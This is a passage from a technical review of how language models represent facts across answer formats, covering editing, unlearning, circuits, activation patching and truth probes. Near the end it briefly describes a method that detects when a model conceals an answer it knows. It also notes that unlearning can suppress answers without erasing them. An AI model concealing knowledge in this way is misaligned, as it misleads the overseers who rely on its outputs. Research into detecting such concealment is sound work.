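The edits carried over poorly. Only one of the seven editing methods, in-context editing, clearly improved the average score on the other versions, and some lowered it. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) had already found that this approach worked better than the existing editing methods, which struggled to make consistent changes to related facts. The models can evidently use a new fact in several formats when they can read it in the prompt, so the other methods must have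 failed to store it in a way that works across formats.

GRACE, another of the seven methods, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and stores its edits in a separate memory, which it uses when a question seems to concern an edited fact. It was the best method on the edited questions, but it did worse than the unedited model on every other kind of question. The added memory may have pushed the model toward the new answer even when the question called for "yes" or the letter of an option. This result comes from how GRACE works, so it doesn't show that models store facts separately when they learn them from ordinary text.

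An edit can also fail when only the wording of the prompt changes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested three editing methods on the edited prompt and on other expressions of the same fact. ROME and MEMIT are designed to find and change the parameters that hold a fact, while SAKE steers the model's hidden states. The last column gives the results after Shi and colleagues added a training step that favors edits with stable internal representations.

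| Method | Model | Edited prompt | Other wordings | Other wordings, with added training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99% | 74% | 80% |
| ROME | Llama 2 7B | 100% | 67% | 76% |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 72% | 39% | 55% |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 7B | 76% | 54% | 69% |
| SAKE | GPT2-XL | 95% | 84% | 91% |
| SAKE | Llama 2 7B | 97% | 81% | 88% |

ROME's edits worked almost perfectly on the edited prompt but failed on a quarter to a third of the other wordings. A natural explanation is that the edit changed the path from one prompt to the answer, and other wordings reach the answer partly by other paths. This is more plausible than the model storing the fact separately for each wording. Failures across formats should be explained the same way unless they are clearly more common than failures across wordings.

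The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) edited facts in models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It made the edits with statements and tested them with ordinary questions. Its improved method made 45% of previously wrong answers at least partly correct in one comparison and 33% in another, so a user who edits a fact by stating it should still expect a wrong answer more often than a right one. Questions differ from statements in both wording and format, so the figures don't show how much of the loss comes from each.

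The way researchers score an edit can also make formats appear to differ. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of scoring the same 1,000 edits. The first counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The second requires the model to write the new answer and not mention the old one within 50 tokens.

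| Editing method | New answer more probable than old | Model writes the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 51.5% | 1.8% |
| IKE | 68.8% | 0.4% |

A model guessing at random between the old and new answers would favor the new one about half the time, so a score near 50% doesn't show that a method changed half of the facts. MEND's 51.5% is compatible with almost total failure, and the gap between the columns is weak evidence about whether generation and probability scoring use different knowledge. IKE's score is well above half, so some of its edits probably did shift the probabilities without producing the new answer.

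### Erasing a fact

Machine unlearning trains a model to forget particular information while keeping its other abilities. It is a stricter test than editing, because a fact that has really been erased should be missing in every format.

In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning carries over to other formats. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so they knew the models had learned the facts in fine-tuning. Unlearning lowered performance on the original questions, but its effect varied considerably when the same information was presented as multiple choice, an analogy, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, an odd-one-out puzzle or a comprehension exercise. Performance was measured differently in each format, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

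*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that after unlearning scientific claims, models made many errors on the questions used in the unlearning but far fewer on questions that reworded the same claims. The forgetting looked strongest on true/false questions and on questions that ask whether a reason explains an assertion, and weaker on multiple-choice and fill-in questions. The paper concludes that current methods suppress responses without removing the claims from the model.

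The ranking of formats supports that conclusion. If the model had lost the claims and was guessing, it should have made more errors on multiple-choice questions than on true/false ones, because a random choice among several options is wrong more often than a random true/false answer. Instead, it made more errors on true/false questions. Unlearning may have taught the model to give the wrong answer on particular statements, which it could do without losing any knowledge.

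Unlearning also damaged claims that the model was supposed to keep, and this damage was greatest on fill-in questions and least on multiple-choice questions. Yet fill-in questions had resisted deliberate forgetting. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that each format has its own store and unlearning mainly damages some of those stores, because the same formats should then have suffered on both sets of claims. The accidental damage was probably greatest on fill-in questions because writing an exact answer is the first ability a model loses when training disturbs it, as happened in the experiments by Davidson and colleagues.

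Some researchers now call a fact forgotten only when a model no longer reveals it in any format. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests each fact with three kinds of question. For the fact that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, the direct question names the shuttle and asks for the number of seconds. The reversed question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. Each question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in versions, and the fact counts as forgotten only if no answer reveals it.

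The reversed question is useful because a model may have learned only to avoid the answer when it sees the name. But the test is very demanding, since a fact fails if any of 45 answers (three questions in 15 versions each) reveals it. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of revealing the fact, 60% of facts would fail, even though very few individual answers would reveal one. A single leak shows that the fact, or a clue to it, is still in the model, but counting such failures exaggerates how easy the facts are to retrieve.

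Unlearning in one format sometimes carries over to another. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes training a model on multiple-choice questions about a person until it gives every option the same probability. Although the training used only multiple choice, the models then refused more than 90% of open questions about that person. This is expected if multiple choice and free generation share a store of facts, and difficult to explain if they have separate stores.

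However, a model can learn to decline questions about a named person without forgetting the facts. The paper argues that the method produces real unlearning because the models were also as uncertain as random guessing on a set of probing questions. But the method trains models to spread their probability evenly, so this uncertainty could also be a learned response to questions about that person. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all the facts were about people.

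A stronger experiment would control the format of both teaching and erasure. Joshi and colleagues suggest teaching information in one format and unlearning it in another, or teaching it in two formats and unlearning it in only one. For example, a researcher could teach a model facts about invented authors through both open and multiple-choice questions, then erase them using only the open questions. If the model can still answer the multiple-choice questions, it may have stored the facts separately for each format, or the erasure may have suppressed only the open answers. A second group of facts, taught and erased only through open questions, would help distinguish these explanations. If erasure only suppresses open answers, the model should do about equally well on multiple-choice questions about both groups. If the model stores facts separately for each format, it should do much better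 on the group taught in both.

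## Do different formats use the same mechanisms inside the model?

Researchers can also compare which components produce the answer in each format. If two formats use the same components, they probably draw on the same information. Finding different components is weaker evidence that the information differs, because two circuits can read the same stored fact.

### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". They describe recall in three steps:

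1. In the early layers, the feed-forward blocks add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token ("Music").
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position in the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the right attribute ("Apple") from the subject's hidden state.

To find the order of these steps, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from reading other parts of the prompt, a few adjacent layers at a time. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, but in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

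Researchers applied the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into next-token scores, to hidden states from earlier layers. In one upper layer of GPT-2, the top tokens for the subject "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". Close to half of a subject's top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, compared with 4% in GPT-2 for the average of the subject's initial token vectors. The subject's hidden state therefore holds many associated facts before the model extracts the one it needs.

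A language model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at "Australia" depends only on the text up to that word. If an open question and a multiple-choice question both begin "What is the capital of Australia?" and nothing before the question differs, the hidden states at "Australia" are identical. For such prompts, the two formats can't use separate stores of knowledge when the early layers add information about Australia. They could still do so at later positions, because the attention heads that extract an attribute often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters, as Geva and colleagues found.

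When verifying a claim, a model could also start from "Canberra" and retrieve the country, as the results on reversed questions suggested. This extends Geva and colleagues' account and is not one of their findings, because they tested only prompts that end just before the answer.

The account has gaps even for free generation. Geva and colleagues studied only correct predictions and observed the extraction step in about 70% of them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward blocks play a key role in GPT-style models, while Qwen models rely more on attention. Many studies that compare formats use Qwen models, in which the first step may work differently.

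### How researchers find a circuit

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how much worse the answer gets. The simplest form, zero-ablation, sets the component's output to zero. Components rarely produce such an output in normal use, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Resampling ablation avoids this by replacing the output with the component's output on another prompt of the same kind.

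Activation patching uses the same substitution to find out what information a component carries. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The capital of Australia is" and record the activity of one component.
2. Run it on "The capital of Japan is".
3. Run the Japan prompt again, but give that component its recorded activity from the Australia prompt.

If patching a component moves the answer from "Tokyo" toward "Canberra", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Suppose the log-odds of "Canberra" over "Tokyo" are 6 on the Australia prompt and −6 on the Japan prompt, and patching raises the Japan prompt's log-odds to 3. The patch has moved the log-odds by 9 of the 12 points between the two prompts, or 75%.

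Researchers then add the components with the largest effects to a set until it reproduces the model's original behaviour closely enough to count as a circuit. This standard is called faithfulness. Testing every connection is slow, so some studies estimate the effects from gradients, which makes the circuit approximate.

Patching gives causal evidence, unlike a correlation between activity and accuracy. But it doesn't show that the model needs a component, because others may take over when researchers disturb that one. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, suspected such backup behaviour when some of their patching results conflicted.

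### Instructions and examples

The clearest evidence of shared mechanisms concerns two styles of free generation. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On one set of words, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving antonyms varied by a factor of four depending on the prompt.

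Yang and colleagues converted the output of each attention head into words from the model's vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues had done with hidden states. Some heads, which Yang and colleagues call lexical task heads, produced words that describe the task. One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced "cities" on questions about capitals and "companies" on questions about who makes a product. Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, produced the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

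On average over 17 simple tasks, the two prompt styles shared 73% of their lexical task heads. If each style used 50 of the model's 1,024 heads at random, the expected overlap would be only 2 or 3 heads. However, the criterion for a task head was loose, because a head qualified if one of its top ten tokens matched a list of task words on at least 10% of prompts. Related tasks also shared many heads, so overlap alone doesn't show that a head carries the same information in both styles.

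The patching experiment tests that directly. Yang and colleagues took bare prompts such as "Japan:", which don't say what to do and which the model had answered incorrectly. They patched the task heads with their average activity from instruction prompts, multiplied by a scaling factor, and then did the same with example prompts. Averaging over many prompts keeps information about the general task and blurs out any particular answer. Both sources raised accuracy by similar amounts. In a control, patching the same heads with activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads therefore carry a signal about the specific task, which works in much the same way whichever prompt style it came from.

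Prompts that led to right answers activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. Because this is only a correlation, Yang and colleagues also patched failed prompts with the average activity from successful ones. Scaling up this activity repaired some of the failures, and more retrieval heads then wrote the right answer. The patch specified the kind of fact to retrieve but not the fact itself, so the model must already have had the answers it went on to give. The unequal-access account predicts this result, with the task signal acting as the cue.

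Some failures happened because an example in the prompt also fit another task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America", the car's country, instead of "Dodge", its producer. North Korea is both the producer and the country of the Hwasong-6 missile, so that example fits both tasks. Ambiguous prompts like this one weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the other.

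Lexical task heads are only part of the mechanism. Their causal effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues' method finds only signals that translate into recognizable words. They cite earlier work on function vectors, another internal representation of a task, which models produce with mostly different heads when given instructions than when given examples. They did not test multiple choice or fact verification, so the 73% applies only to two ways of asking for a written answer.

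### Computing a sum and checking it

Writing an answer and checking one can use different parts of a model. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems with solutions. Each problem required adding two single-digit numbers, and the model had to say whether the solution was valid.

| Solution shown to the model | What is wrong |
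|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | Nothing |
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | The sum |
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | The final answer |
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | Both, in the same way |

All four models could produce the correct sum every time. When only one of the two numbers was wrong, the weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, judged about 60% of cases correctly, and a version of it trained for mathematics judged 99% correctly. When both numbers were wrong in the same way, all the models did poorly, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% correctly.

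The circuits explain this failure. Fewer than 0.1% of a model's connections were enough to reproduce its verdicts, and they included attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the two numbers match. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads. They compare the two stated numbers, so the model accepts "16" and "16".

To test this, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with the same error in both places and replaced the activity of six consistency heads with their activity from solutions in which only the sum was wrong. This was enough to determine whether the model detected the error. Six randomly chosen heads served as the control.

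The models computed the correct sum too late for these heads to use it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, could recover the correct sum only from the higher layers, after the middle layers had done the comparison. Bertolazzi and colleagues then added the hidden state at the first digit of the stated sum in layer 22 to the hidden state at the second digit in layer 1. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the matching errors rose by around 81 points, with no marked loss on solutions in which only the sum was wrong. The other models improved too.

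This is strong evidence that generation and verification can use different mechanisms, but it doesn't favour separate stores. The verification circuit could use the sum once it arrived early enough, so the problem was access. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, and its last few layers at the end of the prompt could in principle read what layer 22 had computed at earlier positions. The model apparently had not learned to use the sum in those last layers, and a larger model might have.

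Writing out the working would solve the timing problem, because a sum that is already in the text is available to every layer at later positions. This may be partly why GPT-3.5's verdicts were steadier in the study by Song and colleagues when the model solved the problem first.

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied only single-digit addition, so it is less clear how far their result applies to facts. A model that judges "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has no second statement of the answer to compare it with. But Geva and colleagues found that models extract attributes in the upper layers, so a verdict on a fact could also come too early if it formed in the middle layers.

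### Short answers and long ones

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found differences in circuits that correspond to the mismatch they measured between short and long answers. For each of four Qwen models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, they chose 30 facts that the model got right in both the short and the long answer and 30 that it got right in only one.

They used zero-ablation to measure how much each attention head and feed-forward block contributed to each token of an answer:

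importance = (logit − logit without the component) / logit

The logit is the raw score that the model gives the token before it turns scores into probabilities. If a token's logit is 20 and falls to 17 without a certain head, that head's importance is 0.15. The researchers then added components, starting with the most important, until the set recovered 90% of the original logit. They compared the sets for the short and the long answer in six ways:

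| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Containment | Components in both circuits, as a share of the smaller circuit |
| Intersection over union | Components in both circuits, as a share of all those in either |
| Pearson correlation (attention heads) | The heads' importance scores |
| Pearson correlation (feed-forward blocks) | The blocks' importance scores |
| Spearman correlation (attention heads) | The heads' ranking by importance |
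| Spearman correlation (feed-forward blocks) | The blocks' ranking by importance |

If two circuits have 40 and 60 components and share 24, the containment is 24/40, or 0.60, and the intersection over union is 24/76, or 0.32. Two answers can differ in length and word order, so the researchers calculated the similarity of every pair of tokens and found the matching with the highest total similarity.

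All six measures were higher for facts that the model got right both times. Containment was 0.55 for these facts versus 0.50 for the others, and intersection over union was 0.32 versus 0.27. A classifier using all six measures told the two groups apart 78% of the time according to the paper's summary and 76% according to its detailed results, compared with 50% for guessing. This discrepancy hardly matters because the margin of error with 240 facts is about 5 points. The ranking of attention heads alone worked as well as all six measures together.

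Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that inconsistent answers come from different internal processing. But their comparison has a serious confound, because one answer in every inconsistent pair was wrong. A circuit that leads to a wrong word, or gives weak support to the right one, might look different even if the format had stayed the same. Comparing two wordings of the short question, one answered correctly and one incorrectly, would show how much of the difference comes from the error. The classifier also needs the model's activity in both formats, so a user who has only one answer can't use it to predict an inconsistency.

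The overlap scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Two circuits that each contained a random half of a model's components would have an expected containment of 0.50 and an expected intersection over union of about 0.33, close to the values in the study. Smaller circuits would overlap much less by chance, so the same scores could indicate a lot of sharing. If the circuits for consistent facts were larger, they would overlap more for that reason alone.

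Even when a model answered correctly in both formats, the two circuits shared less than a third of their combined components. A model can therefore reach the same right answer using partly different circuits, so low overlap is poor evidence that the formats draw on separate stores of knowledge. Overlap was slightly lower for facts the model answered inconsistently, which would fit any of the three accounts.

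### Choosing an option and finding its label

Researchers use the term "symbol binding" for matching a chosen option to its label. Lieberum and colleagues compared three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU questions. They scored each answer both by its label and by the probability of its text.

| Parameters | Accuracy by label | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
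| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The middle model contained some of the knowledge but couldn't output it as a letter, and it did no better than chance on an artificial test that required only the label of a given option. Its low score when answering by label therefore comes at least partly from the answering stage.

Lieberum and colleagues then looked for the components that produce the letter in the largest model, using six MMLU subjects on which it did well. Of its 5,200 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. The most informative were the "correct letter heads", which at the last position give most of their attention to the label of the correct option and copy that letter to the output. An earlier head, in layer 24 of 80, brings information from the text of the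 correct option to the last position. The correct letter heads use this information to locate the label by something like its place in the list, such as third. When the labels were random letters, this description explained only part of the correct letter heads' behaviour.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on a task that requires binding answers to labels but no outside knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists four colors with labels. Every model tested always named the right color when it could write the word, but some failed to pick the right letter. Since the fact was in the prompt, those errors arose at the answering stage.

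To find where the model chooses a letter, the researchers ran each question twice, once with the right answer at A and once at B, and used only the questions the model got right both times. They then copied the hidden state at the last position from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state after layer 24 was enough to switch the answer from one letter to the other. On the color task, states from earlier layers did not switch it. On HellaSwag, layer 24 was also decisive, though layers 22 and 23 had a small effect. Layers after 24 raised the probability of the chosen letter.

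Unusual option labels, such as Q, Z, R and X, added another step. The hidden states of Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in later layers. A model can therefore identify the right option and still give the wrong answer if it makes a mistake in this switch.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe a similar division of work in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, the valid answers rise to the top of the rankings, and in the second half the model chooses between them. Pythia 6.9B leaned toward option A in its middle layers, which resembles the position preferences seen in models' answers. To test the two stages, Gupta and colleagues patched hidden states from a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative into MMLU questions.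 The model still answered A, B, C or D after patches in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after patches in later layers.

These studies show that models use mechanisms specific to multiple choice to answer such questions, and that these mechanisms can fail even when the knowledge is available. They provide little evidence on whether the knowledge comes from a different place than in other formats. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately left out how the model works out which option is right, and Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only on questions the model had answered correctly. The circuits describe how models answer multiple-choice questions correctly, so the causes of most wrong answers still have to be inferred.

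### Separating the request from the answer

A hidden state can contain the answer to a question, and it can also contain information the model uses to find that answer. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these content and routing in *From Parameters to Answers*, a study of instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. If the question is which continent Kenya is in, the content is "Africa" and the routing is the information that the question is about Kenya.

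To measure content, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of the question for six countries, two from each of three continents, and averaged the states by continent. The differences between the three averages define a two-dimensional content space. To measure routing, they took the difference between the states for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the parts that lay in the content space or related to choosing between listed items. They then deleted or reversed what was left and measured the effect on the answer. As a control, they made eight random changes of the same size and subtracted the effect of the most damaging one.

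At all 36 layers of Qwen, the routing direction indicated which of the two countries the question was about, but deleting or reversing it affected the answer only from layer 28 on. A hidden state can therefore contain information many layers before researchers can detect the model using it. The measured direction also captured only part of how the model represented the request. Reversing it at layer 32 made the model prefer the other country's continent on 15 of 96 questions, while replacing the entire hidden state did so on all 96.

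Wei and colleagues also tested whether a change calculated from one kind of answer works for another. They calculated the change from "Africa" to "Asia" using questions that ask for a continent's name, and applied it to questions that ask for an adjective. All three models shifted toward "Asian". They then tried questions that ask for an invented code, which the prompt explains (for instance, "dax" stands for Africa). They tested only codes that the models could use correctly, and the change carried over for just 1 of 11 sets.

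The change may have failed to affect the codes because it came too late in the model, which is a simpler explanation than separate stores for different formats. Wei and colleagues made the change at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, 33 of 34 in Gemma and the last layer in Llama. The codes work much like the labels in multiple choice, and Olmo settles on a letter about three quarters of the way through. If these models settle on a code at a similar depth, changing the continent so late can't affect it. The success with adjectives is also less convincing at the end of the model, where pushing toward "Asia" may make "Asian" more likely simply because the two words have similar vectors. Making the change soon after the content forms would be a better test in both cases.

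In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues tested how a model chooses between two facts. The prompts named two countries, such as France and Germany, and asked for the capital of one. In the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, they changed the part of the hidden state that indicated which country to answer for. From the same altered state, they could then steer the model to either capital. The full test succeeded on 24 to 28 of 40 questions in one group and 32 to 34 of 44 in another, depending on the layer. On those questions, the model had both capitals available and still had to choose between them. It could therefore answer wrongly even when retrieval had worked, which fits the answering-stage account. None of the three instruction-tuned models passed the full test, so this is evidence about one model on one task.

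The results also depend on how the researchers define a component. When Wei and colleagues used one routing direction for all pairs of countries, deleting it in the later layers had little effect, which suggested that the model was by then processing the content rather than the request. When they fitted a direction to each pair in Qwen, deleting it in those layers still damaged the answer. The second deletion also changed the hidden state about five times as much, so its larger effect may come from the size of that change.

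### A test between formats

Yang and colleagues moved activity between two styles of free generation. Moving it between free generation and verification would test the separate-stores account more directly than comparing circuits. A researcher could ask a model to complete "The capital of Australia is" and to judge whether "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is true. In both prompts, the researcher would replace the hidden state at "Australia" with the one at "Japan" from a matching prompt, in the layers just after the model adds its information about the country.

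If the written answer changed to "Tokyo" and the verdict on "Canberra" changed to "False", both formats would depend on the same information about the subject. If only the written answer changed, the model would be checking the claim another way, perhaps starting from "Canberra". Patching "Canberra" as well would test this. Patching in a third country instead of Japan would show whether the verdict follows the particular fact or only reacts to the disturbance. The results might also differ between facts that a model answers consistently and facts where its answers vary by format. The second group matters most for explaining why formats disagree.

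## Can internal states show what a model knows?

Researchers can try to read what a model knows from its hidden states instead of comparing its answers. If the model represented "Canberra" as the right answer whether the city appeared in a statement, in a list or as a short answer, its conflicting answers would come from how it turns that representation into an answer.

### Training a truth probe

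To train a truth probe, a researcher needs statements with known labels, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" (true) and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (false). The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the hidden state *h* at its last token in one layer. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each number in the hidden state:

probability that the statement is true = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

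The probe's weights *w* define a direction in the space of hidden states, often called a truth direction. The probe leaves the model unchanged and gives a new statement a higher score the further its hidden state lies along this direction.

A classifier with thousands of weights can find patterns in almost anything. To check for this, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B and on a copy whose parameters had been replaced with random numbers. On statements about animals, all four probes had an AUROC of 1.00 with the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 with the random one, where 0.50 is chance, so the pattern came from the model's training.

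If a probe trained only on statements also separated right from wrong options and right from wrong short answers, the model would represent correctness similarly in all three formats. This would favor the answering-stage account, though it wouldn't rule out two stores of knowledge that feed one truth signal. If the probe failed on a new format, the result would be harder to interpret, because the information might be missing there or might lie along a different direction. Training a new probe on that format would help tell these two possibilities apart.

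### From statements to questions

Bao and colleagues first trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on negated versions of the same statements.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

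Transfer only required an AUROC above 0.5, which a useless probe would reach on about half the topics. The smallest model's probes failed on all six, which suggests that they often ranked negated statements backwards. They may have learned which words belong together. For example, "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" pairs the right city with the right country but is false.

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on statements also work on questions, using only Llama-3.1-8B. The multiple-choice test used 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and each question came with its correct answer and one wrong answer. The short-answer test used 20 sampled answers to each trivia question. The probes worked on both tests, and generally did better when the prompt included solved examples, even if three of the five examples were wrong. On MMLU, they generally ranked answers better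 than probes trained on MMLU itself, perhaps because simple statements give a cleaner signal to learn from.

The practical gain was moderate. Of the model's sampled trivia answers, 55% were correct. The best probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. This means it kept 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

In all these tests, the probe read the hidden state after the prompt had supplied a complete answer. The experiment therefore shows that the probe transfers between several ways of presenting a candidate answer. It is weaker evidence about free generation, where the model has to come up with the candidate itself.

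### Dependence on familiar wording

A probe can also fail when a statement keeps its meaning but looks unusual. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on true and false statements altered with typos, stray punctuation, odd word order and translation into French and Spanish. It measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability.

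For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple statements, two kinds of probe and P(True) all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three became less accurate as the text became less familiar, and P(True) declined fastest. The hidden states were therefore somewhat more reliable than the model's own judgments, but they also depended on the wording. Accuracy fell about as fast on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in the ordinary test, so a correct answer didn't mean that the representation was robust.

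Haller and colleagues trained and tested probes on the altered text, so the decline can't come from testing the probes on a kind of text they weren't trained on. They attribute the decline to the model's representations. That explanation is reasonable for odd word order, but a typo in a name can remove a clue that a reader needs, and machine translation can introduce errors. Some of the decline may therefore come from the model failing to identify the subject rather than from fragile knowledge about it.

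Haller and colleagues found that the accuracy of one kind of probe fell fastest on the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B. This could be true even if larger models transfer better, as Bao and colleagues found. Bao and colleagues tested whether one direction works for both affirmative and negated statements, while Haller and colleagues tested whether any direction still works on damaged text. A larger model could do better on the first test and worse on the second. Negation hardly affected the probes that Haller and colleagues retrained, which fits the idea that the information was present but sometimes lay along a different direction.

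None of the alterations changed the format. A list of options or a request for a verdict also changes the text around a fact, so we should expect a probe to lose some accuracy across formats even if the model stores each fact once.

### Hidden knowledge

To say that a model knows more than it says, a researcher has to measure both in the same way. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, do this by ranking candidate answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one:

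K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score / all pairs

The score can be external or internal. An external score comes from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer or P(True). An internal score comes from a probe on its hidden states. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than any external score. In practice, the paper compares one probe with three external scores.

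One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
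| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked every pair correctly, so K was 1. But it gave even the best answer a score below 0.5, so a researcher who used it to judge answers true or false with the usual cutoff would have rejected all six. K measures whether right answers score higher than wrong ones, so a model can do well on it without being confident in any of the right answers.

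The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each question once by greedy decoding and 1,000 times by random sampling. Another language model graded the answers, and Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. The probe's K was higher than the best external score's for every model and every kind of question, by 40% on average. The gap is relative, so if P(True) ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank about 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

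P(True) was always the best external score. Part of the difference between what a model writes and what its hidden states contain therefore comes from the familiar gap between generating answers and verifying them. For Llama, most of the difference disappeared once the model could judge the answers.

Some of the knowledge never appeared in the model's answers. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though it appeared in none of the samples. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%, but accuracy reached 32% when the correct answer was always included among the candidates. The model can hold enough information to identify an answer that it will almost never generate, as the formal result on reward models also suggested.

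*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies a similar idea to lists of options, using a model's hidden states to identify which candidate it recognizes. Across eight models, the method's balanced accuracy was 70–87% for known answers and 28–40% for unknown ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Recognition stayed high when a model concealed an answer, but fell to the level of an unknown fact after unlearning had removed the answer. The method could help distinguish suppressed facts from erased ones, although the options in the prompt may cue the model's memory.

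### Hidden knowledge or a misplaced cutoff?

Some knowledge that seems hidden is visible in a model's output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, and the model answered "YES" every time. The researchers compared a probe with the yes/no margin, the difference between the scores the model gives "YES" and "NO" before it answers.

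| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 |
| AUROC of the yes/no margin | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy with a corrected cutoff on the margin | 81% | 94% |

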